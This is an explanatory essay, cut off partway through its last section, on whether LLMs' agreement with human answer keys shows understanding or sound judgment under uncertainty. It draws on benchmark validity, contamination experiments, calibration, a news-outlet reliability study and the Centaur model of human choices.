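# Does agreement with human answers show that an AI system understands, or can judge under uncertainty?

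## What a match with human answers can and cannot show

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers test what LLMs can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks check whether the model's output matches an answer that people supplied. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), long one of the most popular, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, from anatomy to world history. Although its name refers to understanding, its score measures how often a model picks the right option.

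Researchers do not agree on what "understanding" means when applied to an AI system. The journalist Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (2024), found no consensus on how to define the mental abilities that people ascribe to LLMs. Specialists also disagree about whether a model can learn to understand language from text alone. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), roughly half accepted that text could be enough to give a model a nontrivial understanding.

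As a working definition, a system understands an idea to the extent that it can use the idea correctly wherever it applies, including in situations whose wording or surface details are new to it. This leaves open the disputed question of whether flexible use is all there is to understanding or only a sign of some inner process. Epistemic competence is the ability to reach well-supported answers, to know how sure to be of them, and to withhold an answer when support is lacking. It differs from understanding, since a doctor may understand heart disease very well and still be far too sure of each diagnosis.

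### From an output to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. A program compares the model's final number for each problem with the number in the answer key, and the share that match is the agreement score. This is output-based evaluation, which scores only the final answer and ignores the working, hesitations and reasons behind it.

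What a match with human answers shows depends on who supplied the answer key. Sometimes one expert wrote it, so a match shows only that the model agreed with that expert, mistakes included. Often several people label each item and the majority's choice becomes the key. If three of five raters call a news site reliable, the key lists it as "reliable", just as it would if all five had agreed. Other benchmarks preserve the disagreement. If twenty doctors split twelve, six and two over three possible treatments, a model can earn credit in proportion to how many doctors chose its answer. Some keys record behaviour instead of opinion, such as which of two gambles the participants in an experiment took. For these, the correct answer is the one that predicts what most participants did, even if they fell for a fallacy.

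Raw agreement can also come cheap. Suppose an expert has rated 100 news sites, 90 of them reliable and 10 unreliable, and a model answers "reliable" every time. It agrees with the expert in 90% of cases without having distinguished anything. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the expert and the model would agree if each kept its own proportions of answers but assigned them at random. The expert answers "reliable" 90% of the time and the model 100%, so they would agree on "reliable" in 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of cases and on "unreliable" in 0.1 × 0 = 0%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. A second model also agrees with the expert on 90 sites, but it calls five reliable sites unreliable and five unreliable sites reliable. Its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1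 = 82%, and its kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

Kappa corrects for one kind of chance agreement, but it doesn't show why the model agreed. In this simple form, it also counts every disagreement equally, whether the model rated a propaganda site as reliable or a good newspaper as unreliable. Human answers vary too, even among experts. When Bean and colleagues had two expert reviewers apply the same questionnaire to each of 46 papers, the reviewers' average kappa was 0.52 (in a variant that computes chance agreement differently). An answer key written by only one of them would have hidden this disagreement.

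### The same answers from a different process

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. One popular reading defined intelligence as the ability to pass this test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block fixed weak points in that definition by redefining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible verbal responses to whatever anyone types. He then used an imaginary machine to argue against the improved definition.

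Block describes a machine that could hold a sensible conversation but "has the intelligence of a toaster". The number of sequences of sentences that a typist could produce in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team with unlimited time picks out all the sequences that read as a conversation in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would reply, and records them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the tape for sequences that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine searches for sequences that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one, and prints its fourth. Every reply is sensible because a person chose it in advance, so any wit in the conversation is the programmers', not the machine's.

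One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, since by his own rough estimate it would need 10^1500 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The reply is that a definition must hold in every possible case, so a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. Another objection is that the argument discriminates against minds unlike ours, which Block denies. If Martians conversed, traded and wrote journal articles as we do, but with quite different mental machinery, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument excludes only the retrieval of replies that somebody else thought of, and does not require answers to be produced the way humans produce them.

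The objection about size is much weaker for benchmarks. No tape could hold replies for every possible hour of open conversation, but a neural network can easily store the answers to a few thousand fixed questions. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) showed how close a real system can come to Block's table. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. With around 100 copies, scores jumped from near the minimum to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04%.

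Those models had at most 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a tiny fraction of what leading systems have, and the dose was extreme. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of a commercial model's score is memory, but it does show that something very like a lookup table can produce a near-perfect agreement score. No conversation could expose the machine in Block's thought experiment, because by stipulation it has a stored reply to every rewording, but real memorisers have gaps that a tester can find by varying the questions.

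### Failing without lacking the ability

It is no safer to infer from a bad score that a system lacks an ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance, for both machines and people, as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a well-prepared student who panics performs badly despite having it. They think researchers who study LLMs worry almost exclusively about good performance without competence and overlook bad performance despite competence.

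Their best example concerns grammar. In a sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", each verb must agree with a noun some distance away, which gets harder as more clauses are nested inside one another. A 2022 study found that people handled the hardest of these sentences better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples before the test item, the models did as well as people or better, even on deeper nesting than the people had faced. This suggests that the models had done worse largely because they lacked that preparation, not because they couldn't handle the grammar.

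The form of the question can also hide an ability. A model that is poor at answering "Which of these two sentences is better English?" may still assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, which is the more direct measure of whether it tracks grammar. Similarly, a model can fail a hard problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it may first write out intermediate steps.

People can abuse the distinction to protect a favourite theory by blaming each failure on circumstances. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), which also applies the distinction in both directions, says that any such excuse needs independent evidence and that psychologists seldom supply it even for human subjects. Lampinen did supply it by changing the suspected circumstance and showing that the failure went away.

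### Whether the test measures what its name promises

Psychologists met these problems long before language models existed, because intelligence and anxiety can't be measured directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the two classic checks, which date from 1955. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should correlate less closely with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate as closely with reading scores as with scores on other mathematics benchmarks, the benchmark may be measuring reading.

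Tests often have low validity because of shortcuts, surface features that predict the right answer without the ability being tested. The Winograd Schema Challenge, from 2011, was meant to test common sense. In one item, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the model must work out what "it" refers to in "Now, I have to get it repaired". A model could choose the roof through common sense, or just because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues scrambled the items into nonsense and gave them to RoBERTa, an early language model that had scored above 80% on the test. Ananya reports that it still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

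A review by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of how often benchmark makers check for such things. They searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed an LLM benchmark. Twenty-nine experts reviewed those papers.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
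|---|---|
| Used exact matching for at least part of the score | 81.3% |
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Even when there was a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from conveniently available datasets. Relying on such datasets can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it will do with awkward numbers.

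The review is limited because it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and because one reviewer did the main reading for most papers. A benchmark that lacks evidence of validity may still be valid. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they object to the further claim that it measures "logical reasoning".

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, weakens the validity of even a well-designed test. Developers try to filter out verbatim copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, which are harder to filter. In the published training data of the model Olmo 3, they found at least one such duplicate for every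 problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

The team then measured how duplicates affect scores. They took MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in long stories, split its 250 items in half, and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to between 86 and 88%. It rose by the same amount on the other half, whose items the model had not trained on in any form. Training on texts that only resembled the test items changed accuracy little. In a more realistic run, with four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the untouched half than the same models did after clean training.

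In a sense the models learned, but it is unclear what they learned. Olmo 3 did not improve at all on True Detective, a related benchmark of mystery stories, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to MuSR rather than how to reason about stories in general. This evidence is weak, because Olmo 3 initially scored 28% on True Detective, barely above the 24% expected from guessing, and a test that hard might not show a modest improvement. Results also varied between benchmarks. Rewritten logic puzzles barely helped, while rewritten programming tasks also improved scores on a separate programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, as real learning would. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude only that benchmark gains are partly shallow.

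The two contamination experiments call for different precautions. Rewording a question is enough to expose a model that has memorised the answer, but it will not expose one that has learned the patterns of a single benchmark. To detect that, the tester needs a separate test of the same ability, on which the model starts out scoring well above chance.

### How sure, and when to stay silent

An agreement score gives a lucky guess the same credit as a well-founded answer, so it provides almost no evidence of how well a model judges under uncertainty. To test that, researchers ask the model to give a probability for each answer and check its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

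The Brier score puts a number on the quality of such statements. For each answer, take the stated probability that it is right, subtract 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the difference. The average of the squares is the score. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who states 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Some authors add up the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

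Imagine three models that give identical answers to five questions, four right and one wrong, and differ only in how sure they are.

| Question | Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 80% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | right | 80% | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | right | 80% | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | right | 80% | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | wrong | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.16** | **0.20** | **0.01** |

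For model A the sum is four times 0.2², plus 0.8², divided by five. All three have an agreement score of 80%. Model B is overconfident. Model A is perfectly calibrated on these five questions, and yet its confidence is no help in finding the answer to distrust. Only model C could make good use of abstention, that is, of declining to answer: if it kept silent whenever its confidence fell below 50%, it would answer four questions and get all four right. Calibration alone therefore does not amount to epistemic competence. (Five answers are also far too few to establish it; a serious test needs hundreds.)

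### Three views of what a test must examine

Some hold that outputs are enough to show understanding, provided the tests are wide enough. We credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and on this view we should treat machines the same way. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot which behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would have as good a claim to implicit knowledge of a language as a human, however different its mechanism. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. In practice this view leads to harder and more varied benchmarks, and varying the tests does reveal failures. In work from 2024, Erik Arakelyan and colleagues paraphrased test sentences without changing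 their meaning, and the language models they tested changed up to 58% of their decisions on material outside their training data. But it is hard to say when a test is wide enough, because the tester has to think of the variations that would expose a failure before a user comes across them.

Others hold that one must examine the process behind the answers, because two processes that have agreed on every question so far may disagree on the next. A few go further and maintain that LLMs lack judgment altogether, whatever their scores. One way to examine the process is to read a model's intermediate steps. Nouha Dziri's team did this with multiplication by GPT-3, an early LLM, and found correct final products after wrong intermediate calculations. Another way is to study the model's internal activity. Researchers trained a small network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and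 then found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that when the researchers altered this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Correct moves alone could not have shown that the network used an internal board. But such work requires access that companies seldom give to their best models, and a model's written reasoning may not be the computation that produced its answer. Evaluators may also be tempted to mark down any method that differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism and propose generality as the standard instead. By that standard, a network can add if it has a general procedure for addition, however unlike ours, but not if it has only a table of memorised sums.

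On a third view, how much right answers show about a model depends on whether it errs as people do. An examiner can certify a student in a whole subject with thirty questions because human misunderstandings follow familiar patterns, and good questions catch them. If a model misunderstands in ways no student would, thirty right answers are much weaker evidence. The research behind this view includes a formal condition for when a human exam is valid for a model. Whether the exam is valid can differ from one model to the next, and has to be determined from data on errors, not from philosophy. Millière and Rathkopf's warning applies here too, since a strange error may come from the way the tester posed the task. But someone who holds this view need not claim that the model lacks the ability, only that an exam designed for people cannot show whether the model has it.

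The three camps disagree most about Block's machine, which nobody will build. If an actual model scored high, all three would start by changing the questions, but they would interpret the result differently. One would treat it as a wider test of behaviour, another as indirect evidence about how the model produces its answers, and the third as a sample of the model's errors to compare with people's.

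## Rating news outlets: similar verdicts, different criteria

If two different processes can give the same answers, a study of judgment has to compare more than answers. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with news websites. They asked six LLMs whether each site was reliable, compared the answers with professional ratings, and looked for signs of how the models had reached their verdicts.

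### Agreement with the professional raters

The main reference ratings came from NewsGuard, whose raters apply written criteria such as factual accuracy, correction policies and openness about ownership. A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), rates outlets' credibility as low, medium or high.

The team began with 7,715 English-language sites that NewsGuard had rated and tried to download each homepage. Many sites had closed, blocked visitors from other regions or could not be downloaded automatically, and only 2,302 yielded at least 100 characters of text. All six models returned usable answers for 2,286 of these, of which NewsGuard had rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

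A program removed scripts, styling and menus from each page, leaving mostly headlines and descriptions. The models received one outlet at a time, with no definition of "reliable" and no examples. They had to return a verdict, a political label on a five-point scale from left to right, and three lists of keywords: the reasons for the verdict, the words on the page that had led to it, and a summary of the page's content.

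The models rated between 85 and 97% of NewsGuard's unreliable outlets as unreliable. They did worse on the reliable outlets: GPT-4o mini rated 32% of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. (*Decoding AI Judgment*, an early version of the study with only three models, gives 33% for GPT-4o mini.) These results are connected because a model that readily rates any site unreliable will catch most of the bad ones. The published figures put GPT-4o mini's overall agreement with NewsGuard between 76 and 82%, and its kappa between about 0.53 and 0.64. A platform that filtered news by GPT-4o mini's ratings would hide almost a third of the outlets NewsGuard rates reliable.

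The team could also compare the verdicts with MBFC's ratings for 916 outlets. The models often agreed with more than 90% of the ratings at either extreme but disagreed with each other about medium-credibility outlets. GPT-4o mini rated 75% of those unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash divided them more evenly. A medium-credibility outlet has no obvious correct label when the only choices are reliable and unreliable, so part of this disagreement may only reflect where each model sets the threshold.

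The errors also had a political pattern. Among outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. To keep group sizes from distorting the comparison, Loru and colleagues drew 40 outlets from each combination of political leaning and reliability, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The smallest group had only 40 outlets, so repeating the draw added no new outlets to it. They do not think the models have partisan preferences. They suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so a model marks down legitimate conservative journalism that shares some of the vocabulary. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. These are also errors only by NewsGuard's standard, and the gap might be larger or smaller under different ratings.

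For reliable outlets, the models listed keywords such as "local news" and words for neutrality and transparency. For unreliable ones, they gave "misinformation" and "conspiracy" as reasons and identified "trump", "biden" and "deep state" as decisive words on the page. The summaries of the two groups overlapped heavily, which suggests that the sites covered similar topics in different tones. Right-leaning keywords were associated with unreliable outlets, but the team inferred each keyword's leaning from political labels that the models themselves had assigned.

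A simpler check gives better evidence of how the models reached their verdicts. The team withheld the homepage and supplied only the web address, then compared F1 scores. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of outlets a model put in a class that belonged there with the share of outlets in that class that it found. Without the homepage, GPT-4o mini's score fell only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77, while Gemini's fell from 0.86 to 0.78. Much of the agreement with NewsGuard could therefore come from what the models had already learned about each outlet, and GPT-4o mini may have relied very little on the page. This is not necessarily a fault, since a media expert would also recognise most of the names. But the check can't distinguish knowledge of the outlets' general reputations from knowledge of NewsGuard's own ratings, and the latter would be a form of contamination.

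### People and a model follow the same steps

The second part of the study used a procedure that both people and a model could follow. Each chose five of six criteria for judging a news site, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, scored the site from 1 to 5 on each chosen criterion, and gave an overall verdict. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran as a series of separate agents, one per task, and the agent that ranked the criteria had seen only the site's address. The human participants were 50 Italian speakers with no training in assessing news, who each rated six Italian-language sites in a session of 15 to 20 minutes. Some sites blocked the model's downloads, so the human and model ratings could be compared on only 27 outlets.

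The model and the people both ranked factual accuracy first. The model also consistently put ownership transparency (whether a site discloses who owns and funds it) among its top three criteria, but people rarely chose it, and those who did often ranked it last. People overall gave more weight than the model to manipulative language and professional writing. Their rankings also varied more, as expected when comparing fifty individuals with repeated runs of one model.

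The model's verdicts also differed from the participants'. It rated 77% of the outlets they considered reliable as unreliable. It flagged every outlet that NewsGuard rates unreliable, though it again flagged many reliable ones as well. The participants' verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's.

"Same answers, different reasons" is therefore a misleading summary of the study. The models largely agreed with the professional raters, but those raters did not rank the six criteria. The untrained participants who did rank them often reached different verdicts from the model. Ownership transparency, which the model favoured and these participants neglected, is one of NewsGuard's own criteria, and Loru and colleagues acknowledge that the model's priorities resemble those of professional fact-checkers. Taken at face value, the rankings suggest that the untrained participants, more than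 the model, were judging by surface features.

Some later accounts claim more than the study reports. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, citing the news study as evidence that people often withheld firm judgment when the evidence was mixed, while models stayed confident. That difference would bear directly on epistemic competence, but the study's main text reports no measure of confidence in the verdicts, and its procedure required a yes or no from both the people and the model. Walter Quattrociocchi, who worked on the study, also describes an experiment with 50 people and six LLMs in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, but only one model followed the same procedure as the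 people.

### Why reported reasons are weak evidence of process

The model generates the keywords and rankings just as it generates the verdicts. When asked which words decided its verdict, it produces a plausible list that may have little to do with whatever produced the verdict. The ranking of criteria is weaker evidence still, because the model made it before reading anything on the site. It shows which criteria the model lists as important in judging news, but nothing in the study connects the ranking to the verdicts.

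*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people, too, may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Experimental subjects were sometimes unaware that something had influenced their response, or even that they had responded. When asked to explain their responses, they relied on their own theories of what would plausibly cause them. Critics have since argued that people do have some access, and that researchers should ask when they have it.

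Loru and colleagues apply a double standard. They take people's ranking of factual accuracy first as a likely sign of deliberate reasoning about content, but attribute the same choice by the model to word associations. Background knowledge about people and machines might justify this difference, but the rankings cannot, because both put factual accuracy first.

A better way to find out whether a factor influenced a verdict is to change only that factor. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with five small open models that judged text summaries. In most of their experiments, each model compared two paraphrases of the same summary. The researchers varied only the labels naming each summary's supposed source. The labels were sometimes true, sometimes swapped, and sometimes credible-looking badges that carried no information.

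Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanation often changed with the labels. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a sizeable share of these explanations (about 43% for Mistral) leaned towards what the label suggested, while the other three models showed little of this. In another test, the judges first saw swapped labels and then learned the true ones. They changed their verdicts in 76 to 85% of cases, though the summaries were the same. The figure fell to between 5 and 22% when the researchers made the judges quote their evidence and fix their notes before scoring.

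Because the summaries were equally good, any preference was arbitrary and easy to overturn, so these rates would probably be lower for summaries of unequal quality. The researchers also give no confidence intervals, but they could show that a label had an effect without relying on models' self-reports. Germani and Spitale (2025) studied a task closer to news ratings in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. They had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 topics and found that information about the source biased the evaluations.

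The same method would work for news outlets. A tester could show a model a respected newspaper's homepage under a conspiracy site's address, and the conspiracy site's homepage under the newspaper's address. If the model's verdicts followed the address rather than the page, it would be judging by reputation rather than content. To test whether ownership matters to the model, the tester could delete the ownership statement from a page and see whether the verdict changes. It is harder to tell whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer, a problem that comes up again with abstract puzzles.

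### Epistemia and the seven fault lines

Loru and colleagues coined the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a website is trustworthy gets a fluent verdict with reasons, which reads like the result of an investigation whether or not one took place.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc built a general theory on this idea in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An LLM produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the words so far, picking one, and repeating. The three argue that nothing in this procedure separates true continuations from false ones, so an answer is correct only when the likely words happen to match the facts or when an outside mechanism forces them to. They then divide judgment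 into seven stages, and at each stage they find a fault line, or difference, between humans and LLMs.

| Fault line | People | LLMs, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | See a situation with objects, people and intentions | Cut a string of characters into tokens |
| Experience | Use remembered events, intuitive physics and learned concepts | Use statistical associations |
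| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason with causal models and counterfactuals | Rely on surface correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Cannot monitor uncertainty and must always produce an output |
| Value | Commit themselves, with real stakes | Predict tokens and bear no consequences |

The description of text generation is broadly right, but it doesn't support the conclusion. It covers how a model outputs words but not how it computes their probabilities, and any understanding would have to be in that computation. The Othello network also only predicted moves, yet it used an internal representation of the board to do so. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) similarly objects to slogans such as "just autocomplete", which in his view present one real feature of these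 systems as the whole.

The difference between people and models in causal reasoning also looks less sharp when people are tested. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 LLMs short everyday scenarios. In one, a bowl of soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everyone gets this right. When the soup is on the table instead, both people and models often fail to see that "colder" is now the better answer. People averaged 71% over the whole test, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Inattention does not seem to explain the human errors, because people in a second group of 70 tended to repeat their mistakes, and even justify them, when they were shown questions they had already got wrong.

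The researchers then found some neurons inside the models that responded to the specific content of a scenario, such as soup or stoves, and others that responded to its abstract causal structure. When they disturbed these neurons, the content-sensitive ones turned out to be disproportionately responsible for the models' human-like answers. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in people as well as in LLMs. For people, they infer this from similar errors, since nobody can run the same experiment on a human brain, and similar errors can have different causes. The finding casts doubt on the idea that people generally reason with clean causal models, but it doesn't support the idea that LLMs do.

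Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, object to how the comparison is set up. They accept the warning about fluent answers and agree that an LLM has no lived experience and bears no responsibility. But they point out that the theory compares a person supported by colleagues, records, instruments and institutions with a model cut off from its search tools, its users and the organisations that act on its answers. They note that individual people are often badly calibrated and slow to suspend judgment. Much of the reliability of human knowledge comes from practices, such as replication and adversarial review, that catch individual mistakes.

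The news study supports them. NewsGuard is an organisation that rates outlets by written criteria, and participants working alone with a laptop for about fifteen minutes did not reproduce its ratings. A fairer comparison with NewsGuard would use a model that can search for a site's owners and must cite what it finds. But someone still has to decide which cases the model may handle unchecked, and comparing whole practices does not settle that, because it depends on what the model can do by itself.

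### Four proposed tests, and what could count against the theory

Quattrociocchi and colleagues want evaluators to look beyond agreement with human answers, and propose four kinds of test. They did not run them, but news ratings offer an example of each:

- **Handling of uncertainty.** Given a homepage with three headlines on it, does the model lower its confidence or ask for more?
- **Sensitivity to counterfactuals.** If the page's editor had corrected its false stories, would the verdict change, and would it stay put if only the typeface had changed?
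- **Robustness when correlations break.** Does the model catch a hoax site written in sober prose, and does it trust a careful conservative paper that often mentions Trump?
- **Appropriate abstention.** Does it decline to rate an outlet that the tester has invented?

These are good tests, and each could reveal a weakness that agreement with NewsGuard hides. The political errors already suggest that some models would have trouble with the third. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the tests "process-sensitive", but all four still rely on behaviour, since the tester changes the input and reads the output. Passing them would show that a model's verdicts depend on the right things over a wider range of cases, which is the kind of evidence defenders of output-based evaluation have always asked for.

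It is unclear whether passing the four tests would be evidence of judgment under the theory itself. Its proponents hold that epistemia "persists even when outputs are accurate, calibrated, or behaviorally aligned". On this view, a model could pass all four and still only simulate judgment. The theory can be read as making several different claims, and whether any result could count against it depends on the reading.

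Some of the theory's claims are about behaviour and are easy to test. It holds that LLMs rely on surface correlations and rarely admit ignorance, so a model that followed interventions correctly and abstained when it should would be evidence against it. Having to produce an output doesn't prevent an LLM from abstaining, because it can output "I don't know". Other claims are about what happens inside the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that when an LLM writes "I'm not sure", the phrase is just a linguistic construction, with no internal signal of confidence behind it. Researchers can check this by examining a model's internal activity, and some have found such signals, as the section on factual questions describes.

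Someone could still claim that text prediction is not judgment, whatever it achieves and whatever goes on inside the network. No data could refute this claim, so no data can support it either, including the keywords and rankings in the news study. It might be defensible as philosophy, as a conceptual argument like Block's machine, which did not depend on data. Its defenders would have to argue for it from a definition of judgment, and explain why a brain that works by electrochemical signals meets that definition while a network that computes probabilities never could.

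The definition of epistemia has shifted, which affects how one would test it. In the 2025 theory, it is an architectural phenomenon rather than a psychological quirk. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi describes it as a flaw in how people interpret the models. Under that second definition, it is an ordinary hypothesis about users, that fluent answers lead them to check less than they should. A case from Cabitza and Colombo would make a good experiment. One doctor consults a general-purpose LLM. Another uses the same LLM through a system that displays the relevant passages of a clinical guideline beside the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires the doctor to verify and sign each statement before it enters the patient's record. Researchers could plant errors in the summaries and count how many each doctor catches. If the second doctor caught nearly all of them, the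 illusion of knowledge would depend on how people use the model, not just on its architecture.

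## Predicting people's choices in psychology experiments

NewsGuard's raters try to give the correct verdict on each site, but participants in psychology experiments often choose badly. In a typical experiment, people choose between an 80% chance of 4 points and a sure 3 points. The gamble is worth more on average (3.2 points), but many take the sure thing. A model that maximised points would choose the gamble and so predict those people's choices incorrectly.

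In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, an LLM they trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments.

### How Centaur learned to predict people

The team transcribed 160 experiments into plain text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, in tasks ranging from slot machines to memory tests. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. It begins with the instructions and then records, trial by trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed (between double angle brackets) and often what happened next.

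Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The team left those parameters unchanged and added small trainable components, called adapters, which have 0.15% as many parameters. Training adjusted the adapters so that the model assigned higher probability to the keys people had pressed. The rest of the transcript, including the instructions, served only as context.

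The researchers scored each prediction by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the key the person pressed. The average over all choices is the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. A model scores 0.11 if it gave the pressed key a probability of 90%, 2.30 if it gave it 10%, and 0.69 if it gave each of two keys 50%. Like the Brier score, this measure reflects the model's confidence, but it tests predictions of what the person will do, not of which answer is best.

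Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. It averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for unmodified Llama and 0.56 for a collection of established cognitive models, each made for a particular kind of task. With these scores, they typically gave the key a participant pressed a probability of about 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them.

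Centaur had an advantage in this comparison because it could pick up a person's habits from their earlier choices, while each cognitive model used the same parameters for every participant. When the team made Centaur predict each choice independently, in two experiments that allowed this, Centaur only matched the cognitive models.

The team also tested the models on experiments outside the training data. One retold a familiar task with magic carpets instead of spaceships (Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 0.63 and the cognitive model 0.61). Another had three options where the most similar training task had two (Centaur 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the cognitive model 0.98). A third used logic questions based on a law school admission test (Centaur 1.65 and Llama 1.92, with no cognitive model to compare). The logic experiment may be closer to the training data than it sounds, because Psych-101 includes a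 grammar experiment from the same 2021 paper.

Predicting choices in new experiments is much harder than predicting new participants' choices in familiar ones. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models smaller than Centaur on Psych-101. With large enough adapters, a model less than a hundredth of Centaur's size matched Centaur at predicting new participants' choices. But on 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the fourteen beat the best model that had no training on human choices.

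### From fit to cognition

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition and a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They also cite evidence beyond its prediction scores. When Centaur played a slot-machine task by itself, with its own earlier choices as context, it earned about as many points as people do (54.1 on average, compared with 52.8). Its internal activity also predicted participants' brain scans better than Llama's did. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a 2026 critique, they treat replicated behaviour as a sign that the model and the human mind work alike.

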